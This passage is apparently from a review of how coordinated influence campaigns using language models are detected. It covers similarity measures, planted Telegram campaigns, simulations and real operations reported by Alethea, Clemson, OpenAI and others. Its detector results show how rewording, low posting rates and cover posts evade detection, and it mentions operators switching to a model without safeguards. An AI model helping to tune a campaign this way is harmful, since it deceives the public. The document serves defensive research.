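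| Test questions | Chatbots compared | Tf-idf | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Both on one model | 0.927 | 0.891 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | On different models | 0.794 | 0.833 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | Both on one model | 0.930 | 0.987 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | On different models | 0.772 | 0.893 |

Tf-idf was competitive when both chatbots ran on the same model, but its performance dropped more than that of embeddings when the chatbots ran on different models. If these results carry over to campaign posts, a tf-idf search would lose more performance than an embedding search when an operator spreads accounts over several models.

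### What the pair tests leave out

Most of these experiments compared true matches with unrelated texts. In the example where the campaign never names the charity, Tuesday's rewrite scored 0.10 and the ordinary news post 0.17. Two posts drawn at random from a large collection usually share no terms and score 0. A cutoff of 0.05 would separate the rewrite from the random posts but would also flag the news post. The controls of Richard and colleagues are slightly harder to tell from true matches, since two tweets about disasters share a general subject, though they seldom concern the same disaster. The human-written answers in the study by Krishna and colleagues are the hardest comparison in these tests, but they were many times longer than a post.

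In the collections of Huang and colleagues, a text and its rewrite had an average embedding similarity between 0.93 and 0.98, while random pairs averaged about 0.7. With that embedding model, the cutoff of 0.7 that Luceri and colleagues took from earlier work would let through a large share of unrelated pairs.

The models are also old. Richard and colleagues published in 2023, Dash and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and Huang and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The GPT-5.4 test suggests that newer models still leave usable traces of wording in sentences of 20 words or more, but it gives little evidence about posts of ten words.

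Detectors of machine-written text estimate whether a model wrote a post, not whether two posts match, and they are weak on short posts. Dash and colleagues ran five of them on the #StopTheSteal tweets. The average share of copies and rewrites that each labelled correctly ranged from 51 to 64 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, trained a detector on news-like posts of 500 characters. It recognised the output of unfamiliar models but did not generalise to human-written news from another outlet. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), detectors scored close to guessing on social media posts from models with extra training on such text. Ordinary users also have models write their posts, so even a correct label would not show that a post was part of a campaign.

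In the pair tests, the analyst also starts with a small number of candidate matches, but on a platform the analyst has to find them. Suppose the ten campaign accounts are mixed with 1,000 organic ones and each account has one post. Of the 509,545 possible pairs, 45 belong to the campaign. A method that finds all 45 and wrongly matches 1 per cent of the rest produces about 5,100 false matches, so fewer than one match in a hundred is real. Matches that recur over several weeks are more likely to be real, but organic accounts that follow the same events also match repeatedly, so an experiment on accounts has to include them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did this by planting campaigns among real news channels on Telegram.

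## Invented campaigns planted in real Telegram data

Telegram lets anyone open a public channel, a feed that one owner writes and any number of subscribers read. The company moderates little and publishes no list of the channels it removes, so researchers have no labelled campaigns to test detectors on. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a language model write campaigns, mixed them into data from real channels, and measured how well five detectors found the planted campaigns. One detector uses tf-idf on words. The tests on removed Twitter accounts never used that method to separate one operation's accounts from organic ones.

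### Real channels, fictional claims

The real data are all of the messages, about 1.07 million, that 195 public channels published between 1 March and 31 August 2025. A fifth of them concern the wars between Israel and Hamas and between Israel and Iran. To find the channels, the researchers started with six and followed the links that Telegram attaches to forwarded posts, which lead back to the original channel. They then added the 50 outside channels that this first group forwarded most often.

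Both steps favour channels that forward a lot, and most of these channels were pro-Russian or belonged to a group the researchers call "alternative geopolitics". To correct for this, they searched Telegram for neutral, Israeli, Palestinian and Arab, Western, and Iranian channels, and added 28. The collection is still unbalanced. It covers only English and Russian, while the big Israeli outlets publish in Hebrew, so Israeli channels account for 5 per cent of the messages about the conflict.

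A planted campaign consists of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, each with the description and writing style of a real channel. For each channel, the model writes ten cover posts a day reacting to that day's real headlines, and mixes in either one or four narrative posts a day. The researchers kept the campaigns in their data files and never posted them to Telegram.

Some of the claims involve invented organisations, such as a relief group that supposedly diverts aid convoys, much like the charity in Monday's sentence. Others are vague rumours with no distinctive name, such as one that a new humanitarian corridor will open. Antonakaki and Ioannidis call these "named" and "generic" narratives. The generic ones lack the rare names that contribute most of a tf-idf score.

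The campaigns come in four styles:

- Copy: every channel posts the same text.
- Paraphrase: every channel posts its own rewrite of that text.
- Cross-lingual: as in paraphrase, but half the channels write in Russian and half in English.
- Persona: every channel restates the claim in the voice it has borrowed.

The channels post either within five minutes of each other or over six hours, with or without a shared link. Most campaigns run in a calm period, from 1 to 14 July 2025. Three run from 13 to 26 June, the first two weeks of the war between Israel and Iran, when the real channels posted most.

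The researchers tested 20 configurations. Eight covered every combination of style and timing, using ten channels in the calm period. The other twelve varied the size, links, period, type of claim or posting rate. The researchers generated every campaign three times, with new text and different borrowed voices, and averaged the results.

### From matching posts to a suspicious channel

The five detectors look for different kinds of match between two channels:

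- Identical text: both post the same text within an hour.
- Shared links: both post the same web address within an hour.
- Synchrony: both post in the same two-minute slots more often than their activity would predict.
- Lexical similarity: both publish posts within six hours whose tf-idf vectors have a cosine of at least 0.6.
- Semantic similarity: both publish posts within six hours whose sentence embeddings have a cosine of at least 0.85. The embedding model covers English and Russian.

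As before, a link's weight is the number of matching pairs adjusted for how much the two channels post, and a channel's score is the sum of the weights of its five strongest links.

Suppose ten channels each push a message four times a day for two weeks. Each publishes 56 narrative posts and 140 cover posts, 196 in all. If each narrative post matches its counterpart in every other campaign channel and nothing else matches, each link has a weight of 56/196, or 0.29, and each channel scores 1.43. At one message a day, the link weight falls to 14/154, or 0.09, and the score to 0.45. Watching for longer would not raise either score, because the ratio of matches to cover posts would stay the same.

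### How the detectors coped with rewording

The table gives the ROC-AUC for 15 of the 20 campaigns. Except where noted in the row, each campaign has ten channels that push a named claim four times a day in the calm period, with posts spread over six hours and no shared link.

| Campaign | Identical text | Synchrony | Lexical | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
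| Cross-lingual | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Persona | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase, 5 channels | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase, 20 channels | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase, shared link | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase, crisis | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Persona, crisis | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
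| Paraphrase, generic claim | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Cross-lingual, generic claim | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Persona, generic claim | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase, generic claim, once a day | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Persona, generic claim, once a day | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Identical-text matching found every copied campaign but failed on the rest, where its ROC-AUC was often below 0.5 because some real channels also post identical text. A campaign channel with no match scores zero, so it ranks below every real channel that has a match and ties with those that don't, and each tie counts as half. If no campaign channel had a match, a ROC-AUC of 0.41 would mean that about 18 per cent of the real channels did.

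Synchrony and shared links also worked only under specific conditions. Synchrony scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other and about 0.5 or less otherwise. Link matching was perfect when the posts carried a link and at chance when they did not.

The lexical detector still worked on rewritten campaigns, but less accurately. With named claims, ten channels and a calm period, it scored between 0.86 and 0.93. On average, 14 to 27 of the 195 real channels outranked each campaign channel, whereas none outranked the campaigns that copied text. A shared name can keep two reworded posts similar, as in Monday's and Tuesday's posts, and the results for generic claims support this. Without a shared name, the score for the paraphrase campaign dropped from 0.88 to 0.74, and an average of about 51 real channels outranked each campaign channel.

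A shared link raised the paraphrase campaign's score from 0.88 to 0.98, presumably because the web address stayed in the text and acted as another rare term. Studies that strip links before comparing posts would lose this advantage. In the crisis, the score fell to 0.81, as expected when many real channels report the same events in the same words.

On a campaign of only five channels, the detector scored 0.63, and on average 72 real channels ranked above each campaign channel. Part of the reason is that each member has only four partners. But the detector scored 0.91 on the ten cross-lingual channels, which are two groups of five that write in different languages. If the model left invented names in Latin letters in its Russian posts, the two groups would still share a rare term. Shared names cannot be the full explanation, because the cross-lingual campaign also scored higher than the paraphrase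 campaign on generic claims, which have no names. Campaign size clearly matters, but this comparison suggests that the 0.63 also depends on something specific to the five-channel configuration.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis summarise the lexical results for generic claims as 0.74 to 0.80, but their full results also include the persona campaign, which scored 0.92. The higher score is surprising, since channels that write in different voices should share fewer words than channels that rewrite one text. In persona campaigns, the model failed to rewrite some posts and the channels published the originals, so 3 to 6 per cent of the narrative posts were exact duplicates across channels. These duplicates probably contributed little to the score. When persona channels posted within five minutes of each other, all the duplicates fell within the identical-text detector's one-hour window, and it still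 scored only 0.46.

The cover posts are a more likely cause. The same model wrote all of them in response to the same day's headlines, so the planted channels may have resembled each other even in posts that did not push the claim. This would fit the lexical score for paraphrased generic claims, which barely changed when the campaign posted a quarter as often (0.75 against 0.74). Another possible explanation is that ROC-AUC depends only on rank, and a single match may be enough to lift a channel above the many real channels that have none. A run with cover posts and no narrative posts would distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one. Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that their cover posts may be less varied than real ones, since most of the headlines came from Russian state outlets.

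Semantic similarity found every campaign that posted four times a day, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00 regardless of style, language, size or period. For each of these campaigns, if it had n channels, at least 87 per cent of the n highest-ranked channels belonged to it. Overlap between the cover posts cannot explain this result by itself, because campaigns with the same number of cover posts but fewer narrative posts were much harder to find.

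### Campaigns that post once a day

The researchers ran two campaigns that made generic claims, with each channel publishing one narrative post per day. The semantic detector still ranked the campaigns' channels above most real ones, but no longer at the top.

| Semantic detector, generic claims | ROC-AUC | Average precision | Precision among the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, four a day | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
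| Persona, four a day | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Paraphrase, one a day | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Persona, one a day | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Random ranking would give an average precision of about 0.05, so the detector still does better than guessing. But in the paraphrase campaign, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find one campaign channel on average. In the persona campaign, a precision of 0.03 over three versions means that only one of the 30 channels checked belonged to the campaign.

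The scores of real channels explain the drop. In the first week of July, the 100 real channels that the researchers measured had a median semantic score of 0.14, and a tenth of them scored 0.44 or more. A campaign that posts four times a day can reach 1.43, far above these channels. One that posts once a day reaches 0.45 if every narrative post matches, and less if some do not. If the same proportions hold for all 195 channels, about 20 real ones score at least 0.44, which is twice as many as the top ten can hold.

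Instead of checking the top ten, an analyst can lower the threshold until the detector catches most of the campaign. For the quiet persona campaign, the threshold that catches 80 per cent of the members also flags 16.6 per cent of the real channels. With 10 campaign channels and 195 real ones, the detector flags 8 channels correctly and about 32 wrongly, a precision of 0.20. If the same campaign were hidden among 1,000 real channels, the detector would wrongly flag 166 and precision would fall to about 0.05.

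For campaigns that posted four times a day, the threshold that caught 80 per cent of the members flagged at most 0.3 per cent of the real channels, or less than one channel in 195.

For the lexical (tf-idf) detector, Antonakaki and Ioannidis report only the ROC-AUC, not average precision or precision among the top channels. Its ROC-AUC on the quiet persona campaign was 0.87, the same as the semantic detector's, but the two may differ at the top of the ranking, which ROC-AUC hardly reflects. An analyst cannot tell from this experiment how many of the channels the lexical detector flags would belong to a campaign. The researchers have released the campaign labels, the detector code and derived results. They withhold the campaign texts to prevent misuse, but other researchers can request the software that generates them.

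### Which real channels look like a campaign

The average is 16.6 per cent, but communities differ widely. The researchers labelled each channel's political perspective from its description and sample posts. "OSINT aggregators" are channels that collect and pass on open-source reports about the fighting. A dash marks a group for which the researchers give no figure.

| Real channels wrongly flagged | Semantic, quiet persona campaign | Lexical, crisis period |
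|---|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% | – |
| OSINT aggregators | 29% | 56% |
| Iranian and allied | 27% | – |
| Pro-Russian | 16% | – |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% | 8% |
| Israeli | 0% | 62.5% |

The lexical detector flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5 per cent), while the semantic detector flagged none. The columns come from different campaigns in different periods, so something other than the choice of detector could explain the difference. During the war with Iran, Israeli channels may have been repeating the same alerts and army statements, which would give them many phrases in common. The group is also small, so the percentage could change a lot with one or two channels.

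Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the errors to posts within each group already being similar. Aggregators relay reports from the same news agencies, and state-aligned outlets repeat each other. This explanation is plausible for the OSINT aggregators, which both detectors flagged often. The similarity also means that a platform trying to catch quiet campaigns would burden some political communities much more than others, even if its method ignored politics. The researchers advise against using any of these detectors without human review.

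As with the control groups on Twitter, some of the flagged channels might be coordinated in reality. State-aligned outlets are the most obvious candidates.

### How the planted campaigns differ from real ones

The planted channels have only two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use old accounts. None of the five detectors considers account age, so this would not change their scores. But an analyst reviewing the flagged channels could see that ten of them started on the same day, and might recognise a planted campaign more easily than a real one.

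The ratio of narrative to cover posts probably matters more. A loud campaign channel publishes 14 posts a day, and 4 of them (29 per cent) push the narrative. The real channels averaged about 30 posts a day, counting forwards and posts without text. If a campaign channel posted that often and still pushed the narrative four times a day, only 13 per cent of its posts would carry it, and its best possible score would be 0.67 instead of 1.43.

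Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 that is well behind the best models of late 2026, wrote all the campaign text. Based on the comparisons by Qiu and colleagues, a newer model might make the campaigns easier for the lexical detector to find, while using several models would probably make them harder to find.

Each detector also used a single cutoff. Lowering the lexical cutoff from 0.6 to 0.4 would include pairs like Monday's and Tuesday's posts, but it would also include many more pairs of real posts, and the experiment does not show which effect would be larger. The best cutoff may also differ between the calm and crisis periods.

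Unlike most accounts on other platforms, Telegram channels publish many public posts, often about the news. Ordinary users on X write less and cover more subjects, so fewer of them might look alike by chance, but each account would provide fewer posts to compare.

### A background written by the same model

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which the organic channels could read and respond to a campaign. They took the 124 channels that had written most about the conflict and excluded four that had published nothing before June. For the 20 channels that belonged to governments or state media, the simulation replayed their real posts. The language model simulated the remaining 100, using samples of each channel's earlier posts and a feed of recent messages.

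The simulation reproduced the timing of events well. From 1 to 24 June, its daily number of posts about the conflict correlated with the real number at 0.93, compared with 0.81 for a statistical model that scaled activity with the volume of official news. It did worse on quantity and style. On the first day of the war, simulated conflict posts rose to 3 times their usual level, while real ones rose to 10.6 times. A classifier separated simulated posts from real ones by the same channels with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. The score was about 0.75 when the researchers replaced the simulated posts with real ones from earlier months.

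The researchers added campaigns of ten channels to this simulation for a week and ran each condition twice. In the isolated condition, no simulated organic channel read the campaign. In the embedded condition, each campaign channel appeared in the feeds of five organic channels.

| Campaign in the simulation | Semantic, run 1 | Semantic, run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, isolated | 0.61 | 0.58 |
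| Paraphrase, embedded | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Persona with generic claims, embedded | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The semantic detector had found such campaigns perfectly among real channels. The lexical detector scored 0.63 and 0.60 on the isolated campaign, and the other three detectors did no better than chance. The threshold that caught 80 per cent of the campaign channels also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 organic ones, so about one in nine or ten flagged channels belonged to the campaign.

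The researchers blame the background. The median semantic score of the 100 organic channels was 6.1 in the simulation, about 40 times the 0.14 in the real data, and this comparison involved no campaign. A score of 6.1 requires five links with an average weight of 1.2. If two channels publish equally often, that weight means they have more matching pairs of posts than either has posts, so a post can resemble several by the other channel. In the simulation, the channels all reacted to the same official news, and one model wrote all the reactions.

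The campaign channels also published 45.5 cover posts a day, up from 10, because they copied the activity of the channels whose voices they borrowed. If only its narrative posts matched, a campaign channel would score about 0.40, just short of the top tenth of real channels. The extra cover posts could therefore have hidden a loud campaign even if the background had not changed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis think the uniform background was by far the larger cause, but they acknowledge that the simulation changed both at once.

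Other simulations have the same weakness. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that language models act as an "average persona". In one experiment it cites, both GPT-4 and people favoured 33, 50 and 66 when choosing numbers, but GPT-4 picked the less popular numbers much more rarely. Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, found that simulated bot networks differed from both real bots and people in their language and connections. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) argues that plausible-looking text is not enough to validate a simulation of posts on X, because generated posts still differ systematically from human ones.

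A detector tested only on simulated users could therefore look much worse than it would on a real platform. The researchers suggest that the simulation may also resemble a future platform where people have models write most of their posts. The simulation is an extreme version of that future, since real users choose among several models and do not all respond to the same headlines.

### Channels that pick up the claim

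In the simulation, organic channels that could read the campaign began to repeat its claims. The researchers counted a post as a restatement if it had an embedding similarity of at least 0.80 to a narrative post from the previous 24 hours. In the two runs of the embedded paraphrase campaign, 15 organic channels published 46 restatements in one run and 15 published 31 in the other. In the persona runs, 10 channels published 50 restatements in one run and 12 published 24 in the other. Organic channels forwarded campaign posts at most five times, so a search limited to forwards would have missed nearly all of this spread.

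No organic channel restated the claim in the isolated paraphrase campaign, which is good evidence that channels restated it in the embedded campaign because they had read the campaign's posts. The persona campaign had no isolated version. Its claims were vague, and a post mentioning a new humanitarian corridor could match one by coincidence, so some of the restatements may not be reactions to the campaign.

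In each embedded paraphrase run, the semantic detector flagged 11 of the 15 organic channels that had restated the claim (73 per cent) and about half of the other 105. Channels that restated the claim were therefore about one and a half times as likely to be falsely flagged.

The effect could be stronger against a real background, where a channel that never repeats the campaign's message scores low and one that does may score noticeably higher. The experiment does not test this, because real channels cannot respond to campaigns the researchers added afterwards. A detector based on the content of posts cannot directly distinguish a campaign member from a channel the campaign has persuaded. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at the account's history, its position in the network over time, and who influenced whom.

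### Other campaigns with known members

Several other simulations record which accounts belong to a campaign, but their tests address other questions. The largest, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), simulated up to 100,000 civilians with 10,000 campaign accounts. It measured how far the campaign shifted the civilians' simulated beliefs and did not test any detector. Its records could provide labelled data for such a test, but one model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote for both the civilians and the campaign, and detection failed under that condition on the simulated Telegram.

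Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, come closer to studying shared content. They simulated 50 accounts, 10 of which were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In one version, the campaign accounts knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they discussed and voted on strategy. The table shows three ways in which the campaign accounts resembled or supported each other. The tf-idf measure is calculated from reposts, not words.

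| Measure | Goal only | Know teammates | Vote on strategy | Organic accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Tf-idf similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of reposts that went to other campaign accounts | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

Campaign posts were far more alike than organic ones, even though models wrote both. In the simulated Telegram, by contrast, the organic channels themselves looked like a campaign. The organic accounts here came from real Twitter profiles on opposite sides of the 2020 US election, and this simulation did not give everyone the same official news. Orlando and colleagues also measured similarity differently, averaging it across all pairs of posts instead of counting the pairs above a high cutoff.

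The simulation also suggests that a campaign run by models may not vary its wording unless someone tells it to. In strategy discussions, several accounts proposed that everyone use "shared key phrases", and one said it was repeating a message that had already attracted engagement. Orlando and colleagues did not measure word overlap, so it is unclear how far the accounts followed this advice. The reposts would still have exposed the group if the wording had varied, although each configuration ran only three times with ten campaign accounts.

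*BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested existing detectors on 1,907 real Reddit users and 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o-mini. The simulated accounts spread disinformation about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and about American politics, and hid it among discussions of other news. The test measured whether the detectors could identify individual bots, not whether they could find accounts working together.

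| Information the detector used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of posts and comments | 51% |
| Text and account details | 68% |
| Account details, such as how often the account posts | 71–78% |
| Connections between accounts, with the other information | 73–90% |

The text-only method had scored between 70 and 96 per cent on four older collections of bots. On this collection, the detectors that relied on text were nearly useless, since labelling every account as human would have been correct 66 per cent of the time. One account's writing style is therefore weak evidence of whether it is a bot. This is consistent with the Telegram results, which compare posts from different accounts.

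Qiao and colleagues collected the human comments before they ran the simulation, so no human ever replied to a bot. This gave an unfair advantage to the methods that used connections, because they could learn to recognise bots by the missing replies. Accuracy fell at first when the researchers reversed the direction of some connections at random to imitate human replies. No real channel could forward or answer the planted Telegram campaigns either, but this cannot have helped any of the five detectors, which compare only what the channels posted and when.

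## Real campaigns that used language models

The researchers who planted campaigns on Telegram knew every account in them in advance. Investigators have no such list for a real operation, so they know only the accounts that some clue led them to. In the documented cases, that clue has seldom been the wording of the messages.

### Leaked refusals

Language models refuse some requests with stock phrases such as "as an AI language model", and software that automatically posts a model's output will post these refusals too. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for such phrases, then identified and manually checked 1,140 fake accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. The accounts posted model-written text and stolen images, promoted suspicious websites, and replied to and retweeted each other. These connections identified them as a group,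 but detectors of machine-written text could not distinguish them from human accounts.

Shared wording played an accidental part in that discovery, since the shared words came from the model's refusals and not from the campaign's message. Refusals soon became a poor sign of any particular campaign. In *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations*, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) mention thousands of accounts that had posted the same refusal, and similar messages in Amazon reviews. They expected propagandists to start filtering out refusals, but in 2024 The Decoder reported that several operators had accidentally posted OpenAI's system messages.

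Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub described a larger political effort in *Digital Yard Signs* (2024). At least 686 X accounts had posted more than 130,000 times since January 2024, mostly in replies, to support Donald Trump and other Republican candidates. The operators began with OpenAI's models and later moved to Dolphin, a version of Meta's Llama 3 without the usual safeguards. Some posts included the name of the model that wrote them. A reply takes its subject from the post it answers, so the wording of two accounts that answer different posts may overlap in little more than a candidate's name.

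### PromptPasta

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a similar network of at least 400 X accounts. They posted almost only replies, usually 5 to 15 minutes after the post they answered. The first ones appeared shortly before the 2024 US election and expressed distrust of Kamala Harris or support for Trump. In 2025 the accounts mostly praised members of the new administration.

Replies about the same person differed in phrasing but kept the same few adjectives. Those about the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, often called her both "honest" and "transparent". Suppose an analyst collects 10,000 replies to posts about Leavitt, and 5,000 contain her name, 500 contain "honest" and 200 contain "transparent". Two campaign replies share these three terms, and each has two other terms of its own, one found in 200 replies and the other in 500. Their tf-idf cosine is 0.50, below the cutoff of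 0.6 that Antonakaki and Ioannidis used on Telegram. Real admirers who used both adjectives would score the same, and Alethea does not report how often they did so.

Other signs exposed the network. Most of the accounts were opened in batches, on dates when no news event could explain a rush of new users. Their profile pictures came from other people's profiles, stock photo sites and forums, and in a few cases two accounts used the same picture. The accounts posted mainly on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time. Their posts contained no links to outside websites and few hashtags, so the methods that had worked best on older campaigns would have had little to compare.

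Alethea's software, Artemis, flagged the accounts mainly by their attributes and posting behaviour, and Alethea says that varied phrasing made the rest of the network harder to detect. The experiments on paraphrased posts make this plausible, but Alethea publishes no similarity scores, error rate or comparison with a campaign that copied its posts. Alethea also sells Artemis. The report ends with an invitation to request a demonstration, and the web page for Alethea's *How Generative AI Is Being Used and Confused by Inauthentic Influence Campaigns* addresses corporate communications teams and calls such operations "sophisticated".

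The operator appears to have been careless. Accounts used hashtags for the wrong year, such as #Trump2021, and misspelled Leavitt's first name. Such errors could help a tf-idf search, because a wrong hashtag that several accounts repeat is a rare term. Alethea also lists identical replies among the signs of coordination, so some plain copying remained.

A group of about 140 accounts split over the US Justice Department's announcement on 7 July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Some defended the decision and others attacked the attorney general and Trump. One account both praised and criticised the television presenter Rachel Maddow. Alethea thinks the model was following social media trends instead of a fixed script. A detector that compares words could still link accounts on opposite sides, since they use the same names, but it would also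 link ordinary people arguing about the same news.

The evidence that a language model wrote the replies is weaker than the evidence that the accounts were linked. One account posted what looked like an error message, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, produced the same text when Alethea gave it a prompt that might break its rules. Alethea also asked Gemini about the message, and Gemini answered that it sounded like the output of a Google model. This answer adds little, because a model keeps no record of what it has written for other people. Alethea calls the match inconclusive, and the match can apply only to the later posts, because Gemini 2.5 Flash did not exist when the network began posting in 2024.

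The network published about 390 posts a day, roughly one per account. Planted Telegram campaigns that pushed their message at that rate were hard to detect, but they also published cover posts, which diluted the matches. Alethea's accounts published almost nothing except political replies, and 400 accounts form 79,800 pairs that could match. A text comparison might therefore have found much of the network, but nobody has published one.

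### Synthetic voices on TikTok

The TikTok clusters around the 2024 US election involved a different use of AI. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* covers 793,000 election videos that 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024. The researchers built similarity networks from several behavioural traces, kept only the most central accounts, and examined the remaining clusters by hand. They call the two candidates X and Y to avoid identifying anyone.

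The clearest group was 68 accounts that used identical sequences of hashtags in August, so every pair had a similarity of 1. The most common sequence appeared in 624 video descriptions. The accounts posted within five minutes of one another, their usernames began with candidate X's name, and their videos carried the same watermark. More than a third of the videos had a synthetic voice, and the researchers sorted these voices into nine types. They suggest that the operators used several voices to avoid detection. However, TikTok offers text-to-speech voices to everyone, so a synthetic voice alone is weak evidence.

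Shared links exposed a second group, which promoted a film about candidate Y. It had 16 accounts in August and 33 in September. Its posts contained no hashtags, so the method that found the first group could not have found it. In September, accounts promoting candidate X used the same hashtags in a slightly different order. Their posting times revealed them, and only 38.2 per cent of them were also in the group the hashtag method had found.

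Text comparison did not help. The researchers transcribed the videos and compared the transcripts using sentence embeddings, but the network stayed dense however strictly they pruned it. Many users had included the same campaign speeches and news clips, so their transcripts matched. Comments under the same video were also similar because they responded to the same content. The researchers again started with a similarity cutoff of 0.7, which had been too loose for removed Twitter accounts, but they say higher cutoffs still left large clusters.

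These accounts mostly reposted the same videos, sometimes with a new soundtrack or an unrelated clip beside the original. The study found AI-generated voices but gives no evidence that a language model reworded a message for each account. It therefore shows that hashtags, links and timing still worked for detecting coordinated accounts on TikTok in 2024, but it did not test detection of paraphrased scripts. The researchers had no list of confirmed campaign accounts, so they judged each cluster by how many suspicious features its members shared. TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the accounts they identified.

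### What an AI company can see

A company that runs a language model can use its own records to connect comments without comparing their wording. If one user asks for 50 differently worded comments, the records link all 50 to that user. The records also include requests that never lead to a public post.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) covers a Russian operation, which the company named "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". Antoniuk (2026) summarises both in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The local staff they recruited apparently did not know who employed them, and seem to have written much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and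 scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million followers on Facebook. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, draft pitches to editors, and generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments are the only part of either operation that resembles the ten accounts posting about the charity. OpenAI found that they got relatively few likes, views or replies.

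Shared wording seems to have played little part in either discovery. The accounts wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian or Persian and hid their location with VPNs, which route a connection through another country. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian accounts appeared to use the chatbot mostly to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI could then check the successes described in these reports. It judged that stories planted in established media reached more people than posts from fake accounts.

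Other cases from AI companies show a similar mix of uses. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts in Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. It also banned accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose operators invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer critical of the United States, and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles.

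Rewording the same post for many accounts is one of several uses of language models, and it was a minor one in the two operations from October 2026. Graphika, a firm that investigates online networks, reports in *Cheap Tricks* that some AI-assisted operations rely on mass-produced, repetitive content and get minimal engagement. A simple search for shared wording can therefore still connect posts from some campaigns that use language models.

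An AI company's records also have gaps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators seldom stay on one platform and do not always use one AI model. OpenAI's records cannot show what the Clemson network wrote after it moved to Dolphin, an open model that anyone can run on their own computers. Goldstein and Lohn foresaw this problem in 2023 and expected monitoring by AI companies to find only a small subset of campaigns in the long run. They suggested that, in the meantime, social media platforms share the text of removed campaigns so that AI companies could search their records for it. A match would show that a model had written the posts.

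### Plain copying on Japanese-language X

Copying remains common even though rewording a post now costs almost nothing. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied posts from May 2024 to March 2026 that X's classifier had labelled as Japanese. Many came from accounts that wrote mostly in Chinese. Because Chinese does not use kana, the syllabic scripts that Japanese mixes with Chinese characters, the researchers kept accounts whose text was at most about 20 per cent kana and which had at least 13 posts. This left 1,065,150 accounts.

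They then cleaned the posts by removing emoji, links, usernames, spaces and invisible characters, and by shortening long runs of a repeated character. After cleaning, the most common text appeared in 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which had matched exactly before. The 30 most common texts all came from posts that mentioned particular users, so different usernames alone would have made many copies look distinct.

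A text counted as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. An account counted as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts. By these rules, 734,173 accounts (68.9 per cent) were coordinated. The share changed little with the cutoff, from 72.1 per cent of accounts at a cutoff of 30 per cent to 66.8 per cent at a cutoff of 70 per cent.

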